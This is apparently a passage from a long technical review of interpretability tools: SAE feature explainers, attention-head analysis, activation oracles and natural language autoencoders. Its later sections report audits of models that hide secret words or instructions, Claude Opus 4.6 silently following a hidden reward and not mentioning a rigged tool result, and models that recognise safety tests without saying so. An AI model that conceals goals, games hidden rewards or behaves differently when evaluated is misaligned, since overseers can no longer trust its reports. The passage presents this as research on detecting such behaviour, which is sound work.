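After the first round, the improved explainer writes new candidates, mostly for the same features, and the researchers repeat the procedure with it as the new reference copy. On one layer of Llama, the first round raised generative accuracy, He and colleagues' main measure, by 26 points over the explainer trained on labels alone. The second round added less. One feature was first described as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from that description activated it. After two rounds, the description was about shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy, and all the texts written from it activated the feature.

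### Comparison with labels from stronger models

Generative accuracy comes from *SAGE* (2025), which presents an explainer that repeatedly tests and revises its hypotheses. A language model writes ten sentences from a feature's description, and generative accuracy is the percentage of them that activate the feature to at least half of its highest recorded activation. The table gives averages over 300 held-out features per layer.

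| Target model and layer | Activation oracle | Default label | Claude's label | GPT-5's label | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 20 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 31 | 27.0 | 27.8 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 15 | 31.2 | 33.9 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25 | 21.8 | 27.9 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, 10 | 29.7 | 37.6 | 44.4 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
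| Gemma-2-27B, 22 | 10.2 | 16.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

SAEExplainer scores highest in every row, far above the default labels it first learned from. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote labels from example texts, is smaller, at 2.7 to 9.3 points. A significance test on layer 15 of Llama confirmed the lead over GPT-5's labels, but He and colleagues didn't test the smaller lead over Claude's.

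They also report five other measures for each layer. These include an input score, for whether fitting texts activate the feature more than unrelated ones, and an output score, for whether a judge can recognise the effect of strengthening the feature. Of the 36 results in total, SAEExplainer comes first in 31 and ties in one. It loses on the following four:

| Target model and layer | Measure | SAEExplainer | Best competitor |
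|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 31 | Input score | 84.3 | 86.3 (Claude and GPT-5) |
| Gemma-2-27B, 22 | Output score | 38.3 | 40.0 (GPT-5) |
| Gemma-2-9B, 31 | Activation on unrelated texts (lower is better) | 1.19 | 0.99 (Claude) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25 | Activation on unrelated texts (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.04 (GPT-5 and activation oracle) |

The two losses on unrelated texts are negligible. The output score of 38.3 matters more, because a judge guessing among the three options would be right a third of the time. No method does much better than chance on that layer, so even the best-scoring descriptions there reveal almost nothing about how the features affect the output.

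The activation oracle is a weak competitor on this task. *Activation Oracles* (2025) left SAE features out of the final training data. Adding them in an experiment made the oracle much better at describing features, though still no better than GPT-5 mini.

SAEExplainer also has an advantage on generative accuracy, since its training rewards nearly the same thing. The training and test prompts differ, but in both cases a language model writes texts from the description and the target model's peak activation on them determines the result.

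The human evaluation avoids this problem. Three people read a description and picked which of two texts activated the feature. The wrong text was similar in meaning but didn't activate it at all. With SAEExplainer's descriptions, they chose correctly for 43.7 of 50 features on average, compared with 40.7 for Claude's, 37.3 for GPT's and 31.0 for the default labels. Guessing would average 25 correct. This is better evidence than the table, although 50 features is a small sample.

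SAEExplainer doesn't show the consistent decline in late layers that SAEVerbalizer does. In Gemma-2-9B, its generative accuracy was higher at layer 31 than at layer 20. This may be because SAEExplainer always injects the direction after the second layer, which leaves nearly the whole network to process it. That is only a guess, since the two systems use different target models and measures, but training SAEVerbalizer with an early injection point would test it.

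### The Dart example

A score based on the single highest activation can favor unreliable descriptions, and it doesn't penalize wrong details. Suppose the four texts for one description activate the feature at 40, 0, 0 and 0, and the four texts for another activate it at 30 each time. The first description gets the higher score, although the second is far more reliable. And if a description lists six terms and only one of them activates the feature, a text that contains all six still gets the full score.

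The main example in He and colleagues' paper is a feature in layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B. Its default label is "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", but a sentence about HTML written from that label didn't activate it. SAEExplainer's description names the Dart programming language, its "dart:core" library, the file "package:flutter/foundation.dart", the "Zone" class, "async" and "Future". The sentence written from this description contains nearly all of these terms and reached an activation of 135.5, above the recorded maximum of 80.6.

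The new record shows that SAEExplainer found something missing from the default label, and He and colleagues take it as proof that their method goes beyond the labels it learned from. But the previous record came from about three million tokens of ordinary text, and a sentence with so many Dart terms is unlike ordinary text. The result also doesn't show which terms mattered, and some, such as "Zone" and "Future", might contribute nothing.

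The feature's page on Neuronpedia supports part of the description. "Dart" is among the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most, which is evidence that doesn't depend on any generated text. The page's labels by Claude and GPT-5, both written from the feature's top texts, don't mention Dart. They describe code in typed languages, "particularly Swift", with field accessors and heavy punctuation. The feature is active on 0.3% of all tokens, or roughly 9,600 in the sample. It therefore probably activates most strongly on Dart and also activates on similar code in other languages. If so, SAEExplainer's description is right about the strongest activations but too narrow for the feature as a whole.

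Pepper and colleagues found the same conflict when they scored descriptions in two ways. The production score measured how reliably texts written from a description activate the feature, and the recognition score measured how well the description picks out existing texts that activate it. For one feature, "Technical code documentation and explanatory text" scored 0.86 out of 1 on recognition and zero on production, while "A CMake variable that holds the path to a library or executable" scored zero on recognition and 1 on production. This is one of the ten most extreme cases they found, and in all ten the broader description was better at recognition and the narrower one was better at production.

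A judge that accepts any broader term as a match for the label allows vague descriptions, whereas a reward for the highest activation favours narrow ones. For the Dart feature, such a judge would probably accept both "web development" and "the Dart language" as matches for the default label, while the activation reward gives them clearly different scores. The reward also makes descriptions more distinctive. Among pairs of features with very dissimilar directions, 15.9% had unusually similar default labels, while 3.7% had unusually similar descriptions from SAEExplainer.

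When He and colleagues raised the number of candidates per feature from two to six to ten, generative accuracy rose each time and the output score fell each time. They conclude that optimising for maximum activation carries "a penalty on broad semantic fidelity". Further rounds of training could make this worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and two related methods all over-optimise, meaning that real quality declines as training pushes the model further towards its training signal.

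A better reward would also penalise details that don't matter. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same lead author, uses such a reward to train explainers for a different target, the reward models that score chatbot answers during training. The explainer names a behaviour that the reward model seems to favour, such as a style of answer. A language model then adds this behaviour to a low-scoring answer and removes it from a high-scoring one. The description counts as a success only if the first score rises and the second falls. Preference training on this signal raised one explainer's success rate from 32% to 48%.

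The same test would work on SAE features. For the Dart feature, a researcher could take a passage that activates it, remove "Zone" or replace the Dart code with equivalent Swift, and measure the activation again. If removing "Zone" did not change the activation, the term would not belong in the description. If the Swift version activated the feature nearly as much, "Dart" would be too narrow.

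## Attention heads: learning from their attention patterns

A neuron or feature has one activation per token, so it has 100 activations on a 100-token text. An attention head has 5,050 attention weights on the same text, and these show only where the head's information comes from, not what it copies. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives these as reasons why heads are harder to visualise than neurons. It also isn't obvious which texts activate a head most, because the weights at each position always sum to 1.

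### An induction head on five tokens

The best-known heads are induction heads. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes their algorithm. When a token occurs for the second time, the head attends to the token that followed it the first time and copies that token. For the text "Ada Quill met Ada Quill", with each word as one token, an idealised induction head might have the following pattern. Each row shows how much one position attends to itself and to earlier positions.

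| | Ada | Quill | met | Ada | Quill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | | | | |
| Quill | 0.9 | 0.1 | | | |
| met | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | |
| Ada | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | |
| Quill | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

At the second "Ada", the head attends mainly to the first "Quill". It copies that token into the residual stream, which makes "Quill" a more likely next word. At the second "Quill", it does the same with "met". In the first three rows, no token has repeated yet, and the head puts most of its attention weight on the first token, as many real heads do.

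The head can pick out the first "Quill" only if the vector at that position includes the information that "Ada" came before it. A head in an earlier layer adds this information by copying each token forward one position. A full account of the induction head therefore has to include this earlier head. It also has to include the induction head's output matrix, because reversing that matrix's sign would leave the attention pattern unchanged but make "Quill" less likely.

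Induction heads in later layers also match tokens that aren't identical. In Claude Haiku 3.5, Luger and colleagues found one that attends from "gleam", in a poem, to the line break after "dream". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method they used, which breaks an attention score down into pairs of features, one at each position. They found that the head matched on the "ee" sound and copied in the same way as an ordinary induction head.

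### Heads with several unrelated uses

Another head in Haiku was already known to help compute the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the pieces of split words ("interpret" and "ability") and split years ("1" and "776"). When they tried each year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although every example they had seen suggested that it handled all years from 1000 to 1999.

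Looking at a head's strongest cases can hide such additional uses. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the top ten features of each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small and warned that a head with several roles may appear to have only one. Conversely, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) split a small model's weight matrices into simpler parts and found that some parts governing what attention copies were spread over more than one head.

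### A vision model that fills in attention patterns

An attention pattern is a grid of numbers, so a model built for images can process it. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) trained such a model, AP-MAE (attention pattern masked autoencoder), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. Its target models are the three sizes of StarCoder2, a family of models that write code. They have 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and between 720 and 1,920 heads each.

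The researchers ran StarCoder2 on Java files cut to exactly 256 tokens, which gives a 256 by 256 pattern of attention weights for every head. They divided each pattern into 32 by 32 squares and dropped those above the diagonal, which are empty because a token can't attend to later ones, leaving 36 squares. AP-MAE receives half of these and has to reconstruct the other half, so training needs no labels.

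The researchers first had to put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale, because a few tokens receive most of the attention and an error measure based on the raw weights would depend almost entirely on them. With squared errors, a 10% error on a weight of 0.9 adds 0.0081 to the total, while missing a weight of 0.01 altogether adds only 0.0001. Without the scaling, the reconstructed squares were corrupted.

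They trained a separate AP-MAE for each target model on 72 million patterns, in under 100 hours of GPU time. All of these patterns came from completions that StarCoder2 got right, although AP-MAE's main application was to tell right completions from wrong ones. They left out wrong completions as a precaution, because extreme weights had already made training unstable and nobody knew whether wrong completions had unusual patterns.

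Unlike explainers that read vectors, AP-MAE can work on another model without a translation step, because an attention pattern over 256 tokens has the same format in every model. Swapping the AP-MAE versions for the 3B and 7B models raised the reconstruction error by 5% to 10%, and swaps involving the 15B model raised it by 20% to 40%. These results are encouraging, but all three models belong to one family and process the same kind of text.

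### From clusters to predicting mistakes

AP-MAE's encoder condenses each attention pattern into 512 numbers instead of describing it in a sentence. Katzy and colleagues used these numbers to cluster about 110,000 patterns from each head. Some clusters contain diagonal stripes, and others contain vertical lines, which appear when many positions attend to the same token. They also found grids of squares that they had not seen described before. The squares disappeared when StarCoder2 read random tokens, which suggests that they depend on meaningful input.

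The clusters still need interpretation. Katzy and colleagues compare one diagonal pattern to an induction head, but an induction head's stripe can be near the main diagonal or far from it, depending on how far apart the repetitions are. A stripe close to the diagonal could just as well come from a head that attends to nearby tokens. The clustering also separated similar squares of different sizes.

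The researchers then tested whether the clusters could be used to predict StarCoder2's mistakes. For each completion, they listed which cluster each head's pattern belonged to, and trained a classifier based on decision trees to predict from this list whether the model's next token was correct. They trained a separate classifier for each of ten tasks, such as completing a variable name or a closing bracket. Half of the completions were correct, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

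Accuracy was lowest for variable names, strings and true/false values, at 55% to 60%, and highest for predicting the end of a line with the 15B model, at just over 70%. The patterns therefore contain some information about correctness, but for most tasks not enough to be useful as a warning. An obvious alternative is the probability that StarCoder2 gives to its chosen token, which is available without extra computation, but the paper doesn't compare the two.

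### Switching off heads

The classifier relied on a few heads, which differed between tasks. Katzy and colleagues ranked the heads by how far their clusters pushed the classifier towards "correct" or "incorrect", then set the outputs of more and more heads to zero. They tested each setting on 1,000 completions that StarCoder2 had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong.

The largest gain was at line ends with the 15B model, where the number of correct tokens rose by 271, or 13.6% of the 2,000 completions. For strings, the largest gain was 112, with the 3B model. Removing more heads then made performance collapse until every completion was wrong. In the 3B model, this happened after the researchers had removed between 100 and 400 heads, depending on the task and on which end of the ranking they started from. Removing random heads caused a gradual decline instead.

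The 13.6% figure overstates what a programmer would gain, because it is the best of many settings and StarCoder2 originally got half of the test cases wrong. Suppose the net gain of 271 came from fixing 321 wrong completions and breaking 50 right ones. If StarCoder2 were normally right 90% of the time, the same intervention would fix 3.2% of all completions and break 4.5%, making the model slightly less accurate.

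It's also odd that removing heads from either end of the ranking helped. If the heads whose patterns are linked to correct answers produce those answers, removing them should do harm. Katzy and colleagues suggest that several mechanisms in the model compete, so removing one lets another work better, but they haven't tested this. The classifier apparently identifies which heads matter for a task, but not how they matter. Katzy and colleagues therefore present AP-MAE as a way to choose heads for closer study that takes little compute.

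### Descriptions of heads in words

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (Neo, Cohen and Barez, 2024) produced the first automated descriptions of heads, using GPT-4. The method is now mainly of historical interest. It starts with a neuron that promotes a particular next token, such as "as", and finds 20 prompts that strongly activate the neuron. A head counts as active on a prompt if its output contributes unusually strongly to the neuron's activation. GPT-4 is told which prompts the head was active on and explains how they differ from the others. One head was active on "as early as" and "as high as", but not on "such as" or "so long as", and GPT-4 described the phrases that activated it as approximate times, ranges or comparisons.

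GPT-4 then uses the explanation to predict whether the head will be active on ten new prompts. The head explanation score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FP}+\frac{TN}{TN+FN}\right)$$

where $TP$ and $FP$ are the numbers of right and wrong "active" predictions, and $TN$ and $FN$ are the same for "inactive". If GPT-4 calls five prompts active and is right about three, and calls five inactive and is right about four, the score is (0.6 + 0.8)/2, or 0.7. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

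The average score for GPT-2 Large was between 0.565 and 0.575, depending on the number of prompts, which is only a little better than guessing. An uninformative explanation can also score well. If GPT-4 calls all ten prompts active, the second fraction is undefined and Neo and colleagues use only the first, so an explanation that fits every prompt scores 0.7 when seven of the ten are active.

GPT-4 failed to explain induction heads, which respond to repetition within a single prompt. Given prompts that each repeated a different phrase, it wrote that the head responds to "a more complex context or multiple ideas and events". It was better at noticing topics and phrases that recur across prompts.

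A newer approach describes both what a head matches and what it copies. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, applied a standard decomposition to the weights of all 512 heads in Llama 3.2-1B. It writes a head's attention score, before scaling, as a sum over pairs of directions called singular vectors:

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot h_1)(k_i \cdot h_2)$$

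Here $h_1$ is the residual stream at the position that receives information, $h_2$ is the residual stream at the position that supplies it, and $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the pair. If $\lambda_i$ is 5 and the two dot products are 2 and 3, the pair adds 30 to the score. If either dot product is zero, the pair adds nothing. A similar decomposition gives the directions that determine what the head copies.

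Cho and colleagues treated the three strongest directions of each type as SAE features and had a language model label them from example texts. In one head of layer 11, the label for $q_2$ was about festivals and the label for $k_2$ was about months, holidays and seasonal events. This head attends from "pumpkin" back to "Halloween", and that attention weakened when they set $\lambda_2$ to zero. Another pair in the same head has labels about places of origin, so the method can give one head several descriptions.

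The labels for the festival pair had F1 scores of 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.143 for random predictions, though many directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such scores, because the same labelling procedure also produces plausible explanations for random directions. Changing $\lambda_2$ gives better evidence, although it shows only that the pair affects the attention pattern, not that it affects the model's answer.

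Descriptions based on the strongest examples also can't show what prevents a head from responding. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived rules for SAE features of head outputs in GPT-2 small in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. One kind of rule is that a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", and another is that "Montreal" suppresses it. In the first layer alone, over a quarter of the features had a suppressing rule.

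The examples can even suggest the opposite of the truth. One head in Haiku attends mostly between place names, so "links related places" would be a natural description. Luger and colleagues tested it on 185 sentences claiming that five cities were all in one country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the four cities in that country.

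No one appears to have published an explainer trained to describe attention heads in words. The procedure for heads that Feldhus and Kopf describe in their 2025 survey uses GPT-4, and newer methods also prompt general models. These include methods that use only the weights, such as the one in Elhelo and Geva's *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024), and a test in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) that asks Claude to find copying heads.

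SAEVerbalizer or SAEExplainer might be able to describe the singular vectors that Cho and colleagues labelled, since these are directions in the residual stream, the same kind of input both systems take. However, their training on SAE features might not carry over to singular vectors.

### Whether attention patterns explain behaviour

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews an older objection that applies to all work on attention patterns. In 2019, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that removing the tokens with the most attention often changed little. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and that attention may still explain a prediction if an experiment confirms its role.

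Both of the 2019 findings can arise because a head's output is a sum of vectors weighted by its attention pattern. If two positions supply the same vector, moving all the attention from one to the other changes the pattern but not the output. If the first token supplies a vector close to zero, a weight of 0.9 on it has almost no effect. So a pattern alone isn't enough evidence that a token mattered. But the actual pattern may still have played a part in producing the answer, even if another pattern would have given the same one.

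Intervening on heads can settle some of these cases. Elhelo and Geva removed the heads they had identified as mapping countries to capitals. In one test, accuracy on questions about capitals fell from 97% to zero, while accuracy on unrelated tasks stayed at about 90%. Removing random heads instead left accuracy on the capitals questions at 95%.

A small effect from removing a head is harder to interpret. When Neo and colleagues removed heads, the probability of the expected token fell only slightly more on prompts where the removed head was active than on other prompts. Other heads may have compensated for the missing one. A large effect can also mislead, because setting a head's output to zero may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

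Removing a head removes both its attention pattern and whatever it copies. To test the pattern separately, Hayes, Li and Andreas (*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, 2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write short Python programs that predict a head's pattern from the text. They then replaced heads' patterns in the target model with the predicted ones and left the rest of each head unchanged. The programs for four models cost about $150.

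They chose programs by intersection over union, which adds up the smaller of the real and predicted weights over all pairs of positions and divides by the sum of the larger ones. A program can score well on this measure while missing what the head is for. For example, a program that always puts all the attention on the first token scores 2.9/7.1, or 0.41, on the "Ada Quill" pattern above, and 0.82 on just the first three words, before anything repeats.

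Many of the best-fitting programs attended mainly to the first token. For 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head, which makes it more like a label picked from a list than an explanation of that particular head.

The replacement test is more informative. Replacing a quarter of the heads with programs raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by as little as 16% on average across three models. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% when they replaced only 5% to 10% of the heads. But a good program also has to do better than deleting the head. The programs did so at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama 3B, but in TinyLlama the results of replacing and deleting heads were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues conclude that the easiest heads to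 imitate are mostly ones that contribute little to the model's predictions, and that the programs' advantage over deletion comes from the heads replaced later.

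## Reading the state of one layer: activation oracles and natural language autoencoders

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders take in the residual stream at one layer and one token, and describe what it holds on that input. On a passage about Korean court history, a good description might be that the text is a chronicle and that the next token will complete the name of a dynasty. The same layer holds something else on another passage, so the description doesn't explain what the layer does in general. Researchers do study neurons, SAE features and attention heads to learn what they do in general, even though a head's attention pattern also changes with every text.

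Such a description has to be right about only one vector, and the user can check parts of it against the input text. That makes some false statements easy to catch, but it also lets an explainer do well by inferring the text, without finding anything a reader of the text wouldn't know.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* extends the method to a wider range of questions. Each oracle is a copy of its target model. Its prompt contains a layer number, one placeholder token for each activation, and a question, such as whether the text is positive in tone. The researchers rescale each activation and add it to the residual stream at its placeholder after the second layer, as SAEExplainer does with a direction. LatentQA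 instead replaces the vector already there, but when the researchers tried this, the vectors grew out of control during training.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions from LatentQA about the target's system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, using activations recorded during the conversation. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations. This task needs no labels, so it can use any text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B.

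The researchers tested the oracles on models that conceal information. In one test, based on the game Taboo, the target model was fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. Although the oracle had trained only on activations from the model before this fine-tuning, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. On models that follow a hidden instruction encoded in the prompt, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method 52%. Another test used models fine-tuned on facts about 100 fictional people. Given activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name, oracles for the open models got facts such as the person's favourite food right about 14% of the time, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 did so 35% of the time. Copies of the open models that had not been trained as oracles managed about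 5%.

Oracles can also read the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original model's. On models trained to give bad advice, this approach scored an average of 2 out of 5, about the same as an older method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the auditor identified the subject of the bad advice, such as risky investments, but did not recognize that the model was misaligned. Most of these models behaved normally on other subjects, so a higher score may not have been possible.

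### Answers that the text gives away

In the Taboo game the secret word isn't in the input, so an oracle can't find it by recovering the text. An oracle could answer most other questions that way. If the target model is processing a film review, for example, an oracle can recover the review's words from the activation and judge the tone from them. Researchers call this text inversion. It can raise an oracle's test scores without giving the user any information they couldn't get by reading the input.

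*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) traces part of the problem to the LatentQA questions. Many are about details of the prompt that the activations may not retain, so training rewards guessing. The replacement questions come from the target model's written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits the reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part that should be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but plausibly answerable from the target's activations on that text.

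They also built AObench, a set of tests meant to resist text inversion. On a scale where 0 is chance, training on the new questions raised an oracle's score from 0.244 to 0.310. The score reached 0.435 with the full recipe, which also reads five neighbouring layers, trains on text the target wrote and doubles the strength of the injected vector. The oracle's answers also became less vague, although Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal. Oracles given extra training on narrow tasks never beat a linear probe, and in many cases a user could learn the same thing by reading the target's written reasoning.

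Some poor results for oracles come from how researchers scored or used them. On a test for sycophancy, the original oracle was right 50% of the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But in 83% of comparisons between a sycophantic case and an ordinary one, it gave "Yes" a higher probability for the sycophantic case. Asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last token's activation. With activations from the last 50 tokens, it scored 2.10, higher than the target model itself scored with the full text in view.

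### How much confidence an answer deserves

An oracle answers just as fluently when it is guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to assign a confidence to each answer in the secret-word game, testing four oracles on 6,000 questions each.

They report two measures, and the table gives the range of each over the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If an oracle gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 40 are right, the gap is 0.5. The AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

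| Source of the confidence | Correct answers | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Scores for each of the 20 possible words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

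Asking the oracle to rate its confidence doesn't work. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" nearly every time. Scoring each word on a list of possible answers works best and also makes the answers more accurate. When the oracle could write freely, almost all its wrong answers were words like "secret" or "password" that weren't on the list. In a third to a half of these cases, the right word scored highest, so the oracle had extracted information from the activations that its written answer left out.

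However, an auditor who suspects an unknown hidden goal has no list of candidates, so agreement among samples is the safest choice. On the same game, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and kept only the questions on which at least eight agreed. This filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded four-fifths of the questions.

### Reconstructing the text first

When an oracle gets a detail wrong, the user can't tell whether the oracle failed to read it from the activation or lost it while answering. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) separates these steps with a method called AVPO. One model reconstructs the source text from a single activation, without seeing any question. A second model answers questions from the reconstruction alone. This makes text inversion the stated task, and anyone who has the source text can compare it with the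 reconstruction.

The first model learns to reproduce the source, then trains on preferences with DPO, which SAEExplainer also uses. In the reward, 35% depends on whether the reconstruction supports a correct answer about the gist, 35% on whether it supports a correct answer about a detail, and 30% on how well its names and numbers match those in the source. On activations from Llama-3.1-8B, AVPO scored 0.624 for gist and detail combined, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method and 0.423 for an activation oracle. The same language model scored both the training outputs and the test, which probably favours AVPO.

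Results were more mixed in a test on one-sentence summaries of patient notes, which used different measures. The three earlier methods invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for AVPO. But AVPO gave the right name in only 3%. It identified the patient's sex in 70% of cases, no better than guessing without the activation, while the other methods were almost always right. AVPO makes fewer false statements here largely because it leaves details out. Its reconstructions can also be tedious to read. In 37% of outputs from the version that scored 0.624, at least half the phrases were repetitions.

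Auditors usually want to know what the target model has inferred that the text doesn't contain. AVPO learns to reproduce the input, so its training does little to encourage reporting such inferences.

### Turning an activation into words and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) need neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic, and another researcher, Slava Chalnev, arrived at nearly the same method independently. An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the reconstruction error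 $\mathcal{L}$, and researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h,z}\big[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\big], \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\big[\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2\big]}$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is the verbalizer's text, $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's output and $\bar h$ is the average activation.

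Suppose there are only four activations: (1, 0) for French text, (−1, 0) for English, (0, 1) for code and (0, −1) for legal citations. Their average is (0, 0), so always guessing the average gives a squared error of 1. For the French text, the verbalizer writes "a French poem by Baudelaire", and the reconstructor turns this into (0.8, 0.6). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. If the other three errors are the same size, the FVE is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, at the low end of the 0.6 to 0.8 that Anthropic's NLAs reached.

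Now suppose the poem is really by Victor Hugo. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for either poet, the wrong name doesn't change the error, so training doesn't correct the name.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, and in early runs without preparation, some verbalizers ended up producing garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each, then fine-tuned both models on these guesses. This warm start gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 before reinforcement learning began.

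Training takes a lot of compute. For a 27-billion-parameter target model, the reinforcement learning alone took 16 GPUs a day and a half. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so the researchers consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether a verbalizer responds to the vector it receives or mostly writes plausible text. They added and subtracted the activations of words, as in "king" − "man" + "woman", which should give "queen". At the best token position, the explanations named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and hardly ever mentioned the subtracted one. No input text matches such a vector, so this is good evidence that the verbalizer responds to it. The NLAs also revealed most of the secret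 words when given the difference between a Taboo model's activation and the original model's. On models trained to give bad advice, the NLAs did better than questioning the model from outside but worse than the best specialised methods.

### What NLAs found in Claude

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in a Russian reply, the explanations referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't prevent the Russian reply. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples that paired a translated English prompt with a reply in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the most convincing of the audit cases, because the explanations led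 to a correct prediction about something outside the model.

In another transcript, a rigged calculation tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, showed the same early answer.

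The reconstructor lets researchers test an explanation by editing it. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the target's residual stream at one token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The setup is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Claude's public interface. In a similar experiment, they tried to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and succeeded about half the time.

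NLAs may be most valuable for finding out whether a model recognises a safety test without saying so, since a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens from each response and counted a transcript as showing awareness if any explanation referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 4% in ordinary coding sessions, from two conversations about designing evaluations. Pushing the model's activations towards awareness of a test raised the rate, and making the prompts more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

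These results show that the measure moves in the right direction, but not how accurate it is. On a test in which the model could resort to blackmail, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model expressed it in words. Apparently few of the 50 tokens came from the relevant passage.

Accuracy is hard to establish because nobody can observe whether Opus 4.6 recognised a given test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, got around this by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer when it recognises an evaluation. The trained model mostly doesn't mention the evaluation in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. An activation oracle reached a median AUROC of 0.632 over four benchmarks, using the best of 18 ways of querying it. The same model without oracle training reached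 0.580, and the best linear probe was only slightly better than the oracle, at 0.661. They didn't test an NLA, so whether NLAs would do better is unknown.

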